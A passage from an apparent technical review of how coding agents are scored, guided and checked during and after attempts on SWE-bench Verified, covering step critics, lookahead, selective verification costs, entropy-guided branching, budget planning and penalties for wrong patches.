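A simple precaution is to save the patch after every edit and add the saved versions to the candidates. Generating these versions takes almost no extra work, but the verifier then has to pick out the correct one among several similar ones. *Coherence Collapse* also tested a remedy during the attempt, giving GPT-5 feedback based on agreement among parallel attempts. GPT-5's resolve rate rose by 3.0 points, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

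### What a step score predicts

A process reward model usually estimates the chance that the attempt will succeed if the agent takes a particular action now and then carries on as usual. Researchers call this the action value, Q(h, a), where h is the history of the attempt and a is the action. Suppose the agent working on the sympy issue has just opened the file that defines `kernS`. If 60% of its attempts would succeed when it runs the reported call next, and 45% when it edits the function straight away, the two actions have values of 0.60 and 0.45.

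These values depend on the agent. A strong agent may recover from a premature edit that would ruin a weaker agent's attempt, so a model trained on one agent's attempts can misjudge another's.

The values are also hard to measure. A finished attempt gives only one success or failure for each of its steps, and running dozens of continuations from every step would take far more compute than the original attempt. Researchers therefore train on labels that take less compute to produce.

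### Where the labels come from

One way to label earlier steps is to pass the final test result back to them. In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which they call a critic, on 80,000 attempts labelled this way. Labels based only on the final result, like the OpenHands critic's, give no credit for good early work in a failed attempt and don't distinguish decisive steps from pointless ones in a successful attempt.

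They reduced this problem by mixing the final result with the critic's own estimates. Apart from a discount for later rewards, the label for each action is

0.3 × (the critic's current estimate for the next action) + 0.7 × (the next action's label).

Suppose an attempt fails, but the critic gives its next action 0.6 because it has learned from other attempts that this action usually leads to success. If the next action's label is 0.1, the current action's label is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25, instead of the 0 it would get from the final result alone. This mixture worked better than using only the final result or only the critic's next estimate.

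The critic's scores also depend on the discount factor. At 0.9 per step, ten extra steps reduce the value of a success by 65%, so the critic gives higher scores to actions that finish the attempt quickly. Zainullina and colleagues found that the resolve rate rose as the factor approached 1. With stronger discounting, the agent tended to skip steps such as reproducing the issue and testing the fix.

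A developer can also write rules that reward signs of progress. In *SWE-Shepherd*, Dihan and Khan (2026) rewarded commands that ran successfully, opening relevant files, editing the target file and good test results, and penalised repetition. They trained a model on more than 15,000 steps labelled this way, and an agent used it to pick the highest-scoring action at each step. On 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the agent averaged 12.2 steps instead of 15.2, but its resolve rate fell from 57% to 51% and its cost per task rose from $0.029 to $0.053.

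A drop of six tasks could be chance, but a gain was unlikely because the rewards barely differed between tasks the agent resolved (0.489 on average) and those it didn't (0.482). An agent can open the right file, edit it and run tests without fixing the bug, as happened in most of the failures in *Coherence Collapse*.

*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed rules with a rubric for each issue. The rubric lists the files and functions that probably need changes, the kind of edit to expect and a reasonable number of steps. The paper calls its scorer a process reward model, but the scorer is trained on pairs of completed attempts at the same task. In each pair, either one attempt passed the tests and the other failed, or a language model chose one as better under the rubric. While the agent is working, the same scorer rates the history so far plus a proposed action, a kind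 of input absent from its training data.

The remaining option is to ask a stronger model which action is best. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) took 500 successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and sampled five possible actions at each step from weaker and stronger models. They dropped near-duplicates, ran each remaining action, and had GPT-5.6 compare the actions using the results. GPT-5.6 wrote a shared checklist and, for each action, a predicted outcome, an assessment of progress and a score. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce the same output without seeing the results. These labels compare actions taken from the same point, as the model must when it guides an agent. But they record GPT-5.6's opinion after one step, and nobody ran the attempts to the end to see whether the preferred actions led to correct patches more often.

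### One-step lookahead

The simplest way to use step scores is one-step lookahead:

1. Sample K possible next actions from the agent's model, without running any of them.
2. Have the critic score each action, given the history so far.
3. Run the highest-scoring action and add its result to the history.
4. Repeat until the agent submits a patch or reaches its limit.

The system runs only one action at each step, so the attempt never branches. A tree search has to return to earlier states, but coding agents usually work in Docker containers that are hard to save and restore reliably. Zainullina and colleagues explain that the standard checkpointing tool isn't guaranteed to preserve shared memory or communication between processes, and that background processes may not work properly after a restore. Rerunning the earlier commands in a fresh container is slow if they include compilation or tests,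 and the results may differ if any command depends on timing, the current date or an outside service.

Many tasks don't need a perfect copy. SWE-Replay, which branches from stored attempts, usually restores only the changed files, and SWE-Search's tree search works similarly. This is enough as long as the files capture everything that matters, but Zainullina and colleagues expect it to fail on problems such as race conditions, where the bug depends on the timing of running processes.

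They tested lookahead with four candidate actions per step on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using an agent built on a fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. They also used the critic to choose among finished attempts. Some attempts ended before the agent submitted a patch, often because the model ran out of context, so the second column shows results when the agent was rerun up to ten times until it submitted one.

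| Method | No reruns | Reruns until the agent submits |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 16.2% | 22.8% |
| Lookahead | 26.8% | 32.4% |
| Best of 5 attempts | 27.2% | 32.3% |
| Best of 10 attempts | 31.3% | 37.6% |
| Lookahead and best of 5 | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| Lookahead and best of 10 | 41.7% | 44.1% |

One attempt with lookahead did as well as choosing among five ordinary attempts. It is probably also cheaper, because most of an agent's cost comes from reading its growing history, and the candidate actions share that history. Lookahead also works well combined with choosing among several attempts, which suggests that it doesn't just find the same solutions more often. With fifteen attempts and reruns, lookahead raised coverage from 54% to 62%, a gain of four of the 50 tasks.

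The single-attempt experiments used a small sample of 50 tasks. The researchers repeated them ten times, which gives standard errors of about one point, but these errors don't account for the choice of tasks. On the full benchmark, the combined method resolved 40.8% of tasks with eight candidate actions per step and fifteen attempts, but there is no single-attempt result for comparison.

The critic's quality limits the gain from lookahead. Without reruns, lookahead with an 8-billion-parameter Llama critic reached 21.0%, compared with 26.8% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Considering more than about eight candidate actions brought no further gain. Zainullina and colleagues also found that lookahead raised the critic's average scores for attempts that later failed. Picking the top-scoring action at every step favours actions that the critic overrates, just as picking the top-scoring patch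 favours overrated patches, but here the agent also builds on each mistake. The researchers suggest retraining the critic on the failures that this search produces.

*SWE-TRACE* reports a gain with a stronger baseline agent. Its 30-billion-parameter agent resolved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks unaided, 69.9% with parallel attempts and 71.2% when the rubric-based scorer guided each action. Guidance resolved only six or seven more tasks than parallel attempts, but it took 36.5 minutes per issue instead of 63.8 and ran about a third as many commands. With a 4-billion-parameter agent, guidance added less than two percentage points. The results are hard to interpret because the formula for writing a rubric takes the task's test suite as an input, and the paper doesn't specify whether this includes the grading tests, which a deployed system would not have.

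### Written corrections

Lookahead can only choose among actions that the agent proposes. If the agent has misunderstood the bug, all four candidates may reflect that mistake. SWE-PRM, the system in *When Agents go Astray* (Gandhi, Tsay and colleagues, 2025), instead gives the agent written feedback during the attempt. The feedback draws on a list of common errors, such as re-exploring the same code, looping and failing to stop after reaching a solution.

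When commercial models wrote the feedback, the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40.0% to 50.6%, with the largest gains on medium and hard tasks. The added cost was as low as $0.20. Feedback based on the list of errors worked better than feedback without it or telling the agent exactly which action to take. It also shortened the attempts.

This gain is larger than most methods achieve by choosing among finished patches. But as with checklists written by a stronger model, a developer should compare it with the gain from giving the task directly to the model that writes the feedback.

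### Checking only a few steps

Most of an agent's steps are routine, such as opening the next file or rerunning a test, and comparing several ways to do them is wasteful. The system built by Zou and colleagues, also called SWE-Verifier, uses its 4-billion-parameter model to decide when a comparison is worthwhile as well as which action to take:

1. The agent proposes an action and the small model scores it from 0 to 1.
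2. If the score reaches a threshold, the agent runs the action.
3. If the score is lower, the agent proposes alternatives, for a total of three candidates.
4. The small model scores all the candidates, and the agent runs the best valid one.

In the version with the best results, the model writes a short checklist for the action and then scores the action against it in a separate call.

#### What checking costs

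Let x be the cost of the input tokens in an unaided attempt and y the cost of its output tokens. Making n complete attempts and choosing among them costs about

n(x + y) + the cost of the judge.

Checking steps has a more complicated cost because it applies to only some of them and may shorten the attempt. Let c be the share of steps at which the system compares n actions, and z the fraction by which the attempt gets shorter. Let α be the price of cached input (text that the provider has recently processed) relative to new input, and β the cost of the verifier's output relative to the agent's. The total is about

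(1 − z) × {x[1 + αc(n − 1)] + y[1 + c(n − 1)] + c(x + βy)} + the cost of deciding which steps to check.

The first term inside the braces covers the agent's input. All candidates at a step share the same history, so the input for the extra candidates is billed only at the cached price. The second covers the agent's output, which is billed at full price for every candidate. The third covers the verifier, which reads the history and writes a verdict. When the verifier is a small local model, Zou and colleagues count the third term and the final cost as zero.

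The table applies the formula to their example, in which an attempt's input costs four times as much as its output, cached input costs a fifth of the normal price, β is 2 and there are three candidates. It excludes the cost of deciding which steps to check. The break-even columns show how much shorter the attempts must be to offset the cost of the checks.

| Steps checked | Relative cost, agent's own model checks | Break-even | Relative cost, free verifier | Break-even |
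|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.92 | 66% | 1.72 | 42% |
| 15% | 1.29 | 22% | 1.11 | 10% |
| 5% | 1.10 | 9% | 1.04 | 3% |

Checking every step produced the largest reductions in the experiments, 17% for one model and 19% for another. These reductions are far too small to offset the cost of the checks, so a system has to check few steps to stay close to the original cost.

#### What it gained

Zou and colleagues tested several strategies on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with MiniMax-M2.7. To choose among three attempts, they used LLM-as-a-Verifier, the pairwise method that uses the whole score distribution, with MiniMax-M2.7 also serving as the judge.

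| Strategy | Resolve rate | Relative cost | Steps checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 75.47% ± 1.40 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Agent's own model checks every step | 75.27% ± 1.86 | 3.35 | 100% |
| Untrained 4B model checks every step | 76.40% ± 0.69 | 2.26 | 100% |
| Untrained 4B model checks selected steps | 76.93% ± 1.21 | 1.20 | 12.61% |
| SWE-Verifier, score only | 76.93% ± 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.45% |
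| SWE-Verifier, checklist then score | 77.20% ± 0.87 | 1.09 | 3.43% |
| Judge chooses among three attempts | 75.85% ± 0.87 | 3.50 | – |
| Perfect choice among three attempts | 82.20% | 3.00 | – |

The best version of SWE-Verifier raised the resolve rate by 1.73 points, or about nine tasks, and cost 9% more than the unaided agent. The error ranges overlap, with the unaided agent's extending up to 76.87% and SWE-Verifier's down to 76.33%. The evidence on cost is much stronger. Checking every step with the agent's own model and choosing among three attempts each cost more than three times as much as a single attempt, and neither clearly improved the resolve rate.

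Most of the gain is there without training. The same small model gained 1.46 points before any training, although it checked far more steps than it did afterward. Training mainly made it more selective. The version that only gives a score checked 0.45% of steps, or about one check in every five attempts. With so few checks, some of its gain and extra cost may be ordinary variation between runs.

Two choices in the experiment favour SWE-Verifier. The researchers picked each version's threshold using 202 tasks from the same benchmark, and they left the small model out of the cost figures, even though it has to read the history and score an action at every step. A 4-billion-parameter model is cheap to run but still needs a graphics processor.

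The results with another agent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, are more convincing. SWE-Verifier wasn't trained on this model's actions, and all its versions used a threshold of 0.2 without further tuning. The resolve rate rose from 72.60% ± 0.53 to 74.27% ± 1.01 at 1.13 times the cost, and these ranges don't overlap. Choosing among three attempts did about as well, at 74.30%, but cost 4.19 times as much as a single attempt. Always choosing correctly among the three would have reached 80.60%, so a better judge of finished patches could still gain much more than either method did.

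#### When more checking does harm

On the 202 tasks used for tuning, the score-only version resolved 72.28% when it checked 0.47% of steps but 67.16% when it checked every step. The unaided agent resolved 68.48%, with an error range of 3.48 points. Zou and colleagues suggest that the small model is better at spotting a bad action than at ranking similar ones. It learned from varied actions by several models, but in use it compares three proposals from a single model, and these may differ only slightly.

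An earlier experiment compared checking different phases of an attempt, with MiniMax-M2.7 as its own verifier. Checking only the closing phase, about 4% of steps, gave 76.6%, while checking every fifth step gave 75.0%. This is weak evidence for concentrating checks at the end, because each setting was run only once and the results for all the phases fell within normal variation.

Telling the agent that a verifier would choose among its proposals, and requiring it to supply varied alternatives, had a clearer effect. The resolve rate fell to about 70%, more than five points below that of the unaided agent. The agent's attempts were shorter, but the request for alternatives disrupted the early stage when it moves from exploring the code to fixing it. A developer should therefore sample alternatives from the agent's normal prompt rather than ask it for a varied list.

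### Branching where the choice of tool is uncertain

The agent's own probabilities offer a cheaper signal of which steps deserve attention. EGSS, a system described by Mao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EGSS*, measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the available tools, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. The measure is entropy:

H = −Σ P(a) log P(a),

where the sum runs over the tools. If the model gives one tool a probability of 97% and three others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. With probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it is 1.28. Most steps have low entropy, and only a few have a wide spread.

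At the uncertain steps, EGSS samples the next action four times. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judge scores each option for consistency with earlier steps, use of context, priorities, choice of tools and diagnosis of the bug. EGSS ranks the partial attempts by adding the judge's scores and the log-probabilities of the actions, with an adjustment for length, and continues the best ones.

Compared with independent attempts, this search raised coverage on SWE-bench Verified from 74.2% to 78.8% for Kimi-K2-Instruct and from 76.6% to 79.6% for GLM-4.6, with eight candidates per task. It also used 28% fewer tokens on average across sets of four, six and eight candidates.

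EGSS chooses the final patch by using a test suite that combines the tests from all the attempts, then having three models vote. An agent's own tests are not enough. With Kimi-K2-Instruct, 157 of the 440 attempts in which the agent tested its own patch were still wrong. The table shows the effects of the search and the new selection method separately, again with eight candidates. The older selection method combines a vote with an agent that scores each patch.

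| Candidates | Selection | Kimi-K2-Instruct | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | Older method | 66.4% | 68.2% |
| Independent attempts | Combined tests and vote | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| Entropy-guided search | Older method | 70.0% | 71.0% |
| Entropy-guided search | Combined tests and vote | 72.2% | 74.6% |

For both models, the search contributed more than the selection method. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because the paper reports both 70.6% and 68.4% for Kimi-K2-Instruct with four candidates.

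Uncertainty about the tool is only a rough guide to which decisions matter. Entropy over tools may be high when an agent is choosing between searching for a function and opening the file that contains it, even though either would do. It may be low when the agent is about to edit the wrong function, because editing is clearly the most probable action. Mao and colleagues did not compare their rule with branching equally often at random steps, so the benefit could come from branching and pruning in general. Random steps did almost as well as chosen ones in SWE-Replay.

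### Ranking unfinished attempts

A system can also start several attempts, stop them all after the same number of steps and continue only the most promising. Yao and colleagues built such a method, which they call Contextual Early Reward:

1. Run eight attempts for 20 steps each.
2. Retrieve lessons from earlier tasks about which behaviour to trust, and write a checklist that separates the eight attempts.
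3. Score all of them against the same checklist, adding items if several tie for a score.
4. Discard any continuation that scores below the attempt it grew from. Extend the leaders by another 20 steps, with eight new continuations divided among them.
5. After a set number of rounds, let the agent finish the attempt with the top score.

The table compares this with choosing among eight finished attempts on SWE-bench Verified. Token counts are per task and include both the agent and the judge.

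| How the system chose | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Tokens | Qwen 3.6 27B | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.6% | 3.15M | 64.5% | 0.64M |
| SWE-RM, finished attempts | 61.6% | 25.67M | 67.6% | 5.27M |
| Checklist, finished attempts | 63.4% | 25.95M | 69.4% | 5.38M |
| Early scores, 20 steps | 64.8% | 3.96M | 68.6% | 1.89M |
| Early scores, 60 steps | 67.6% | 9.14M | 71.4% | 5.01M |
| Perfect choice, finished attempts | 76.2% | 25.19M | 78.6% | 5.11M |

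For Nemotron, stopping seven of the eight attempts after 20 steps raised the resolve rate by about six points and used only 26% more tokens than one complete attempt. The token saving was smaller for Qwen, whose attempts are short. By step 60, at least one of the eight candidates had finished on all but 17 of the 500 tasks, so the method was mostly scoring finished work by then.

The fairest test of early prediction uses only the tasks on which no candidate had finished by step 20. For Nemotron, selecting by early scores resolved 62.9% of these tasks, compared with 61.1% for the checklist that judged finished attempts. For Qwen, early scores did slightly worse, at 63.7% against 64.8%. Early scoring therefore selects candidates about as well as judging finished attempts, with much less compute.

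The stored lessons give the method some help that the other methods lacked. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote them from graded attempts at other SWE-bench Verified tasks, and more than half of the retrieved lessons came from the same repository as the new task. But their effect seems modest. On 100 tasks, removing them lowered the average resolve rate by 1.3 points for Nemotron and 2.3 for Qwen. Scoring each continuation separately instead of together lowered it by 4.0 and 3.0 points.

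#### Scores that rise with length

These scores are useful only for comparing attempts that have run for the same number of steps. Yao and colleagues took one Nemotron attempt at each of the 500 tasks and scored each attempt on its own every ten steps. The average score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100, although the attempts' final results were the same throughout. The judge gave more credit as work accumulated, whether or not that work was leading to a correct patch.

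The judge's scores were poor estimates of the chance of success from the start, and they became worse at later steps. Their cross-entropy, a measure that penalises confident mistakes heavily, was 0.76 at step 10 and 3.51 at step 100. Giving every attempt a 50% chance would yield 0.69.

A rule that stops any attempt scoring below 0.5 would therefore stop many attempts early and almost none later. A system that compares an attempt at step 80 with another at step 40 would tend to prefer the longer one. Developers can check for this by plotting the average score at each step for stored attempts that failed. If the average rises, the system should compare only attempts of equal length, or adjust the scores for each step separately.

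#### How soon a score can be useful

There is also a limit to how early any score can predict success. Yao and colleagues studied 500 attempts by the smaller model Qwen 3.5 9B and measured how many of the files in the maintainers' fix the agent had opened by each step. Even this information, which a real verifier doesn't have, predicted success poorly. Its AUC peaked at 0.61 at step 25, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

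Half of the attempts made their first edit by step 22 and their first test of an edit by step 28. Before the first edit, a verifier can judge only how the agent explores the code, and many agents explore the right code but still write the wrong fix. The right time to score will differ for other agents, since the one in the *SWE-Shepherd* experiment finished in about 15 steps on average. Developers can get a first estimate by checking when their own agent usually makes and tests its first edit.

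## Deciding how many attempts to make and how much to check them

Checking a patch uses money that could pay for another attempt, and each attempt adds another patch to check. The right balance depends on how often the agent succeeds, which mistakes the verifier makes and how much harm a wrong patch does. Developers can estimate the first two from a pilot, but they have to assign a value to the harm themselves.

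### Planning from a pilot

Iyengar built a planner called SPLIT around the formula for the chance of submitting a correct patch. It works in four steps:

1. Collect several attempts at each pilot task, along with the grading results and the verifier's verdicts.
2. Estimate how solve rates vary across tasks, how closely the models' solve rates rise and fall together, how often the verifier accepts correct and wrong candidates, and how often a repeated call gives the same verdict.
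3. List the allocations that fit the budget. Each one specifies the models, the number of attempts, and either the number of verifier calls per candidate or an acceptance threshold.
4. Predict the success rate of every allocation and choose the highest.

Suppose the budget is 16 units per task, and each attempt or judge call uses one unit. As before, 40% of attempts succeed, and a judge call accepts 90% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones. The system accepts a patch if a majority of its judge calls accept it, then submits one of the accepted patches at random.

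| Judge calls per patch | Attempts the budget allows | Success if calls make independent mistakes | Success if every call repeats the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 4 | 71% | 64% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 53% |
| 9 | 1 | 40% | 36% |

Three calls are best if the mistakes are independent, and one is best if they repeat. Wrongly assuming independence would lose three points here. In Iyengar's experiments, a version of the planner that made this assumption fell 1.2 to 4.8 times as far short of the best allocation as the version that did not. For a coding agent, a judge call on a short patch costs far less than an attempt, which favours more checking, but this may not hold for a call that reads several full trajectories.

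Iyengar fitted the planner on half the tasks in each dataset and tested its choices on the other half. The table shows regret, the number of percentage points by which a choice falls short of the best allocation in hindsight.

| Decision | Planner | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Which models to use, MATH | 0.54 | Strongest model 12.35, equal mix 16.73 |
| Which models to use, CodeContests | 0.62 | Strongest model 0.94, equal mix 2.33 |
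| How many judge calls, MATH-500 | 0.06 | One call 0.10, nine calls 1.69 |
| How many judge calls, GPQA | 0.02 | One call 2.58, nine calls 3.84 |
| Which threshold, SWE-bench Verified | 0.33 | Always 0.5 2.62, no verifier 3.58 |

The 12-point loss on MATH is less serious than it looks. One answer from the strongest model uses about eight times as much of the budget as one from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so a small budget doesn't cover even one answer and the rule submits nothing. Most developers would notice that without a planner. The GPQA result is more instructive, because the rule of one judge call per answer lost 2.6 points there despite being nearly perfect on MATH-500.

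Fixed rules sometimes beat the planner. On CodeContests, using only the strongest model scores about half a point higher than the planner if all models cost the same per token, or if prices grow only with the square root of model size. When prices grow faster, the planner leads, but not by a statistically significant margin. A developer who has one clearly better model and pays similar prices for all models probably doesn't need a planner to choose between them.

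The planner can choose a good allocation even when its forecasts are poor, because an error that affects every forecast equally doesn't change how the allocations rank. On CodeContests, its worst forecast at each budget was off by 3 to 8.5 points on average, but its regret was only 0.2 to 1.2 points.

### Choosing a threshold for a coding agent

The SWE-bench Verified result comes from 492 issues with 22 attempts each by R2E-Gym's 32-billion-parameter agent. The verifier is a model that estimates the probability that each patch is correct, and the planner could use a threshold of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, or accept every patch.

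With one attempt, accepting every patch works best. A threshold of 0.5 causes the loss mentioned earlier, from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejects nearly a quarter of the correct patches and the system has nothing to submit in their place. The planner chose a lenient threshold for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more. Being stricter makes sense with four or more attempts because another correct patch is often available if the verifier rejects one.

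The planner needed separate verifier error rates for easy and hard issues to make these choices. With one pair of rates for the whole benchmark, it chose too strict a threshold for sixteen attempts, and its regret rose from 0.33 to 2.36 points, almost as high as with a fixed threshold of 0.5.

However, with two or more attempts, submitting the top-scoring patch did better than any of these thresholds, so a threshold is mainly useful when the system is allowed to submit nothing.

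### When a wrong patch is worse than no patch

Benchmarks give zero for a wrong patch and zero for no patch. In a real project, a wrong patch can take up a reviewer's time or introduce a security hole. Let a correct patch be worth B more than no patch, and let a wrong one cost C more than no patch. If a patch has probability q of being correct, submitting it is worth

qB − (1 − q)C

on average. This is positive when q is greater than C / (B + C). With r = C / B, the break-even precision is r / (1 + r). If a wrong patch does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should submit only patches that are more than 50% likely to be correct. If it does four times as much harm, the figure is 80%.

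In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues measured how such penalties affect the best number of attempts on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. They generated 200 programs per exercise and submitted the first one that passed the exercise's original tests. A correct program earned one point, a wrong one lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and submitting nothing scored zero. They repeated the calculation with the programs in 1,000 random orders and deducted no points for making more attempts.

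With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero, so the system did best by submitting nothing. At low penalties, the best limit was much higher for Code Llama than for Llama-3.1-70B, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

The limit is so low because, in their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, the share of accepted programs that are correct falls from 84% on the first attempt to 58% and then 42%. The table gives the average score per exercise, calculated from the simplified model's parameters.

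| Penalty for a wrong program | Break-even precision | One attempt | Up to two | Up to three | Best limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | None |
| 1 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 2 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.12 | −0.04 | −0.17 | 1 |
| 8 | 89% | −0.32 | −0.73 | −1.01 | 0 |

The system should keep making attempts as long as the probability that the next accepted program is correct exceeds the break-even precision. With a penalty of four, a single attempt is worthwhile, but allowing a second makes the system worse than doing nothing.

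The break-even calculation still applies to current agents, but the limits won't, because the models are old and the exercises are far simpler than GitHub issues. In the forecasts based on Lu and colleagues' test suites, between 66% and 76% of accepted patches were correct for a task on which 40% of attempts succeed. A penalty of four requires 80%, so even tests written by the best current models aren't enough. On such a task, a verifier that accepts 90% of correct patches would have to accept fewer than 15% of wrong ones to reach that.

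A system can still make many attempts if it can abstain at the end. It chooses the best patch, estimates the probability that this patch is correct, and passes the issue to a person if the estimate is below the break-even precision. The verifier's raw score is a risky estimate, because choosing the top score favours patches that the verifier overrates. It is safer to run the whole selection procedure on the pilot, group the tasks by the winning patch's score, and count how many winners in each group are correct. These counts are rough for small pilots. In a group of 25 tasks with a true rate of 80%, the standard error is eight percentage points.

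### Stopping at the first accepted patch

A system that submits a random accepted patch gains nothing by making more attempts after the verifier accepts one, because every accepted patch for that task has the same chance of being correct. In the earlier example with one judge call per patch, a system that stops at the first accepted patch, with a limit of eight attempts, makes 1.8 attempts on average and succeeds as often as one that always makes eight.

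Iyengar simulated this on CodeContests, using measured solve rates and the problems' public tests as the verifier. Stopping early gave about the same success rate as the fixed plan and used 5% to 25% less budget, with the largest savings at the largest budget. Moving the unused budget to unsolved problems raised the success rate above the fixed plan's, from 15.3% to 16.0% at the largest budget.

A more elaborate version updated its estimates after every rejection and chose which problem and model to try next. Averaged over all budgets, it raised success by 0.56 points over the fixed plan, about as much as choosing the best fixed allocation in hindsight. But it was not significantly better than stopping early and using the leftover budget on other problems, so a developer could start with that simpler rule.

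The gains were small partly because no model ever solved most of the problems. Wrong programs rarely passed the public tests, so it was safe to keep trying. With a more lenient verifier, the extra attempts would go to hard tasks, where accepted patches are more often wrong. If wrong patches are harmful, each task needs its own limit on attempts as well as a share of the common budget.

Stopping early also removes the chance to compare candidates. A system that ranks patches, or runs each attempt's tests on all the others, may do better with eight patches than with the first acceptable one. One compromise is to stop early only when a patch gets a score for which patches in the pilot were nearly always correct. Stopping early also takes longer than running the attempts in parallel, since they have to run one after another.

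### Do the gains shrink as agents improve?

The table lists published gains on SWE-bench Verified for one agent from each study, ordered by the agent's average result with one attempt. "Gap closed" is the selection gain divided by the difference between coverage and that average.

| Study and agent | Attempts | One attempt | Selected | Coverage | Gap closed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
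| Pan and colleagues, own agent | 16 | 20.6% | 32.0% | 42.8% | 51% | – |
| Jain and colleagues, R2E-Gym 32B | 26 | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 55% | – |
| Together AI, DeepSWE-Preview | 16 | 42.2% | 59% | 71.0% | 58% | about 1.9M tokens |
| Ehrlich and colleagues, CodeMonkeys | 10 | 45.8% | 57.4% | 69.8% | 48% | $4.58 |
| *SWE-World*, own agent | 8 | 55.0% | 59.6% | – | – | – |
| Ludwig and colleagues, SWE-Hero-32B | 32 | 60.1% | 64.6% | 79.8% | 23% | – |
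| Wang, OpenHands | 5 | 60.6% | 66.4% | – | – | – |
| Shum and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-Max | 32 | 67.0% | 74.6% | – | – | – |
| Kim and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 67.4% | 73.6% | about 83% | 39% | – |
| Bahrami and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | about 68% | about 75% | about 82% | 54% | – |
| Zou and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 | 75.5% | 75.9% | 82.2% | 6% | 3.5 attempts |
| Kwok and colleagues, three models | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% | – |

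The *SWE-World* line uses the OpenHands verifier because the paper's own verifier reads the grading tests. The token count for DeepSWE-Preview comes from Han and colleagues' later runs of the same workflow.

Agents that resolved fewer than half of the tasks with one attempt gained 11 to 17 points from selection, while stronger agents gained 0.4 to about 8. These results also differ in the number of attempts and the verifier, so we can't tell how much of the decline is due to better agents. For instance, the two smallest gains come from studies with only three attempts.

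Part of the decline comes from smaller headroom, the difference between coverage and the average attempt's success rate. With sixteen attempts, headroom was 22 points for Pan and colleagues' agent, 29 for DeepSWE-Preview and 14.5 for Claude Opus 4.5 in Kim and colleagues' experiments. It is small for very weak and very strong agents, because their attempts at most tasks either all fail or all succeed.

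The other possible cause is that the verifier finds good patches less reliably. Ludwig and colleagues' experiment can separate the two causes because it used 32 attempts for each size of agent and the same set of verifiers. From the smallest agent to the largest, headroom fell from 26.0 to 19.7 points, the share of it that the best verifier captured fell from 30% to 23%, and the gain fell from 7.9 to 4.5 points. If the share had stayed at 30%, the gain would have been about 6.0 points, so smaller headroom explains slightly more than half of the loss. A difference of a few tasks could change that split.

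Li found that judges accept more wrong patches from stronger agents, which is a reason to expect the share to keep falling. But a better verifier can offset this. SWE-RM, also with 32 attempts per task, raised the resolve rate by 11.6 points for an agent that resolved 37.2% of tasks with one attempt, by 10.4 for one at 51.6% and by 7.6 for one at 67.0%. As a share of the tasks that an average attempt failed, the gain rose from 18% to 23%. SWE-RM's training data included attempts by the two stronger agents, which may have helped.

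Headroom also depends on the tasks. The two-round procedure raised Opus 4.5's score by 6.7 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 12.1 points on Terminal-Bench, where it started at 47.0%. Selection may therefore remain just as useful when a team gives a better agent harder work.

### A stronger model or more reasoning

The same money could instead buy one attempt by a better model. Zou and colleagues found that choosing among three attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash resolved 74.3% of tasks and cost 4.19 times as much as one attempt. A single attempt by MiniMax-M2.7 resolved 75.5%, so it is the better purchase if it costs less than about four DeepSeek attempts.

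Such comparisons are easier to make using the cost per additional solved task. Selecting among DeepSeek's attempts added 1.7 points and cost as much as 3.19 extra attempts per task, or about 188 attempts for each additional solved task. For MiniMax, where selection added only 0.38 points, the figure is about 660. A developer can calculate the same figure for a stronger model, or for any other change, and choose the option with the lowest cost.

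Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they think before acting. The strongest evidence for raising it comes from *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026), which had coding agents build the same web application 90 times and checked 14 features. With Claude Opus 4.7, raising the effort from "high" to "xhigh" increased the share of runs with no faults on the first try from 5 of 18 to 16 of 18. The median cost rose by only 9% to 29%, depending on the setup. Reaching the same success rate at "high" would take about seven independent attempts and a perfect selector. Giving the agent a browser testing tool raised the cost by 42% to 68% and didn't improve the software, mainly because most faults were in installation and deployment, which the tool couldn't check.

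This was a single task, and the advantage disappeared in the six runs at each setting that used a short prompt asking for a polished design. Only one run in each group of six was free of faults. Other studies found that the benefit levels off. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) tested three agents with a GPT model called Sol on 83 tasks. Medium effort gave most of the improvement in repairs, and two of the agents did worse at high effort. But all three wrote their best tests at high effort, so a system that generates both might use medium effort for patches and high effort for tests. In *SWE-Master* (2026), raising the limit on an agent's turns beyond 125 turns also brought little further improvement.

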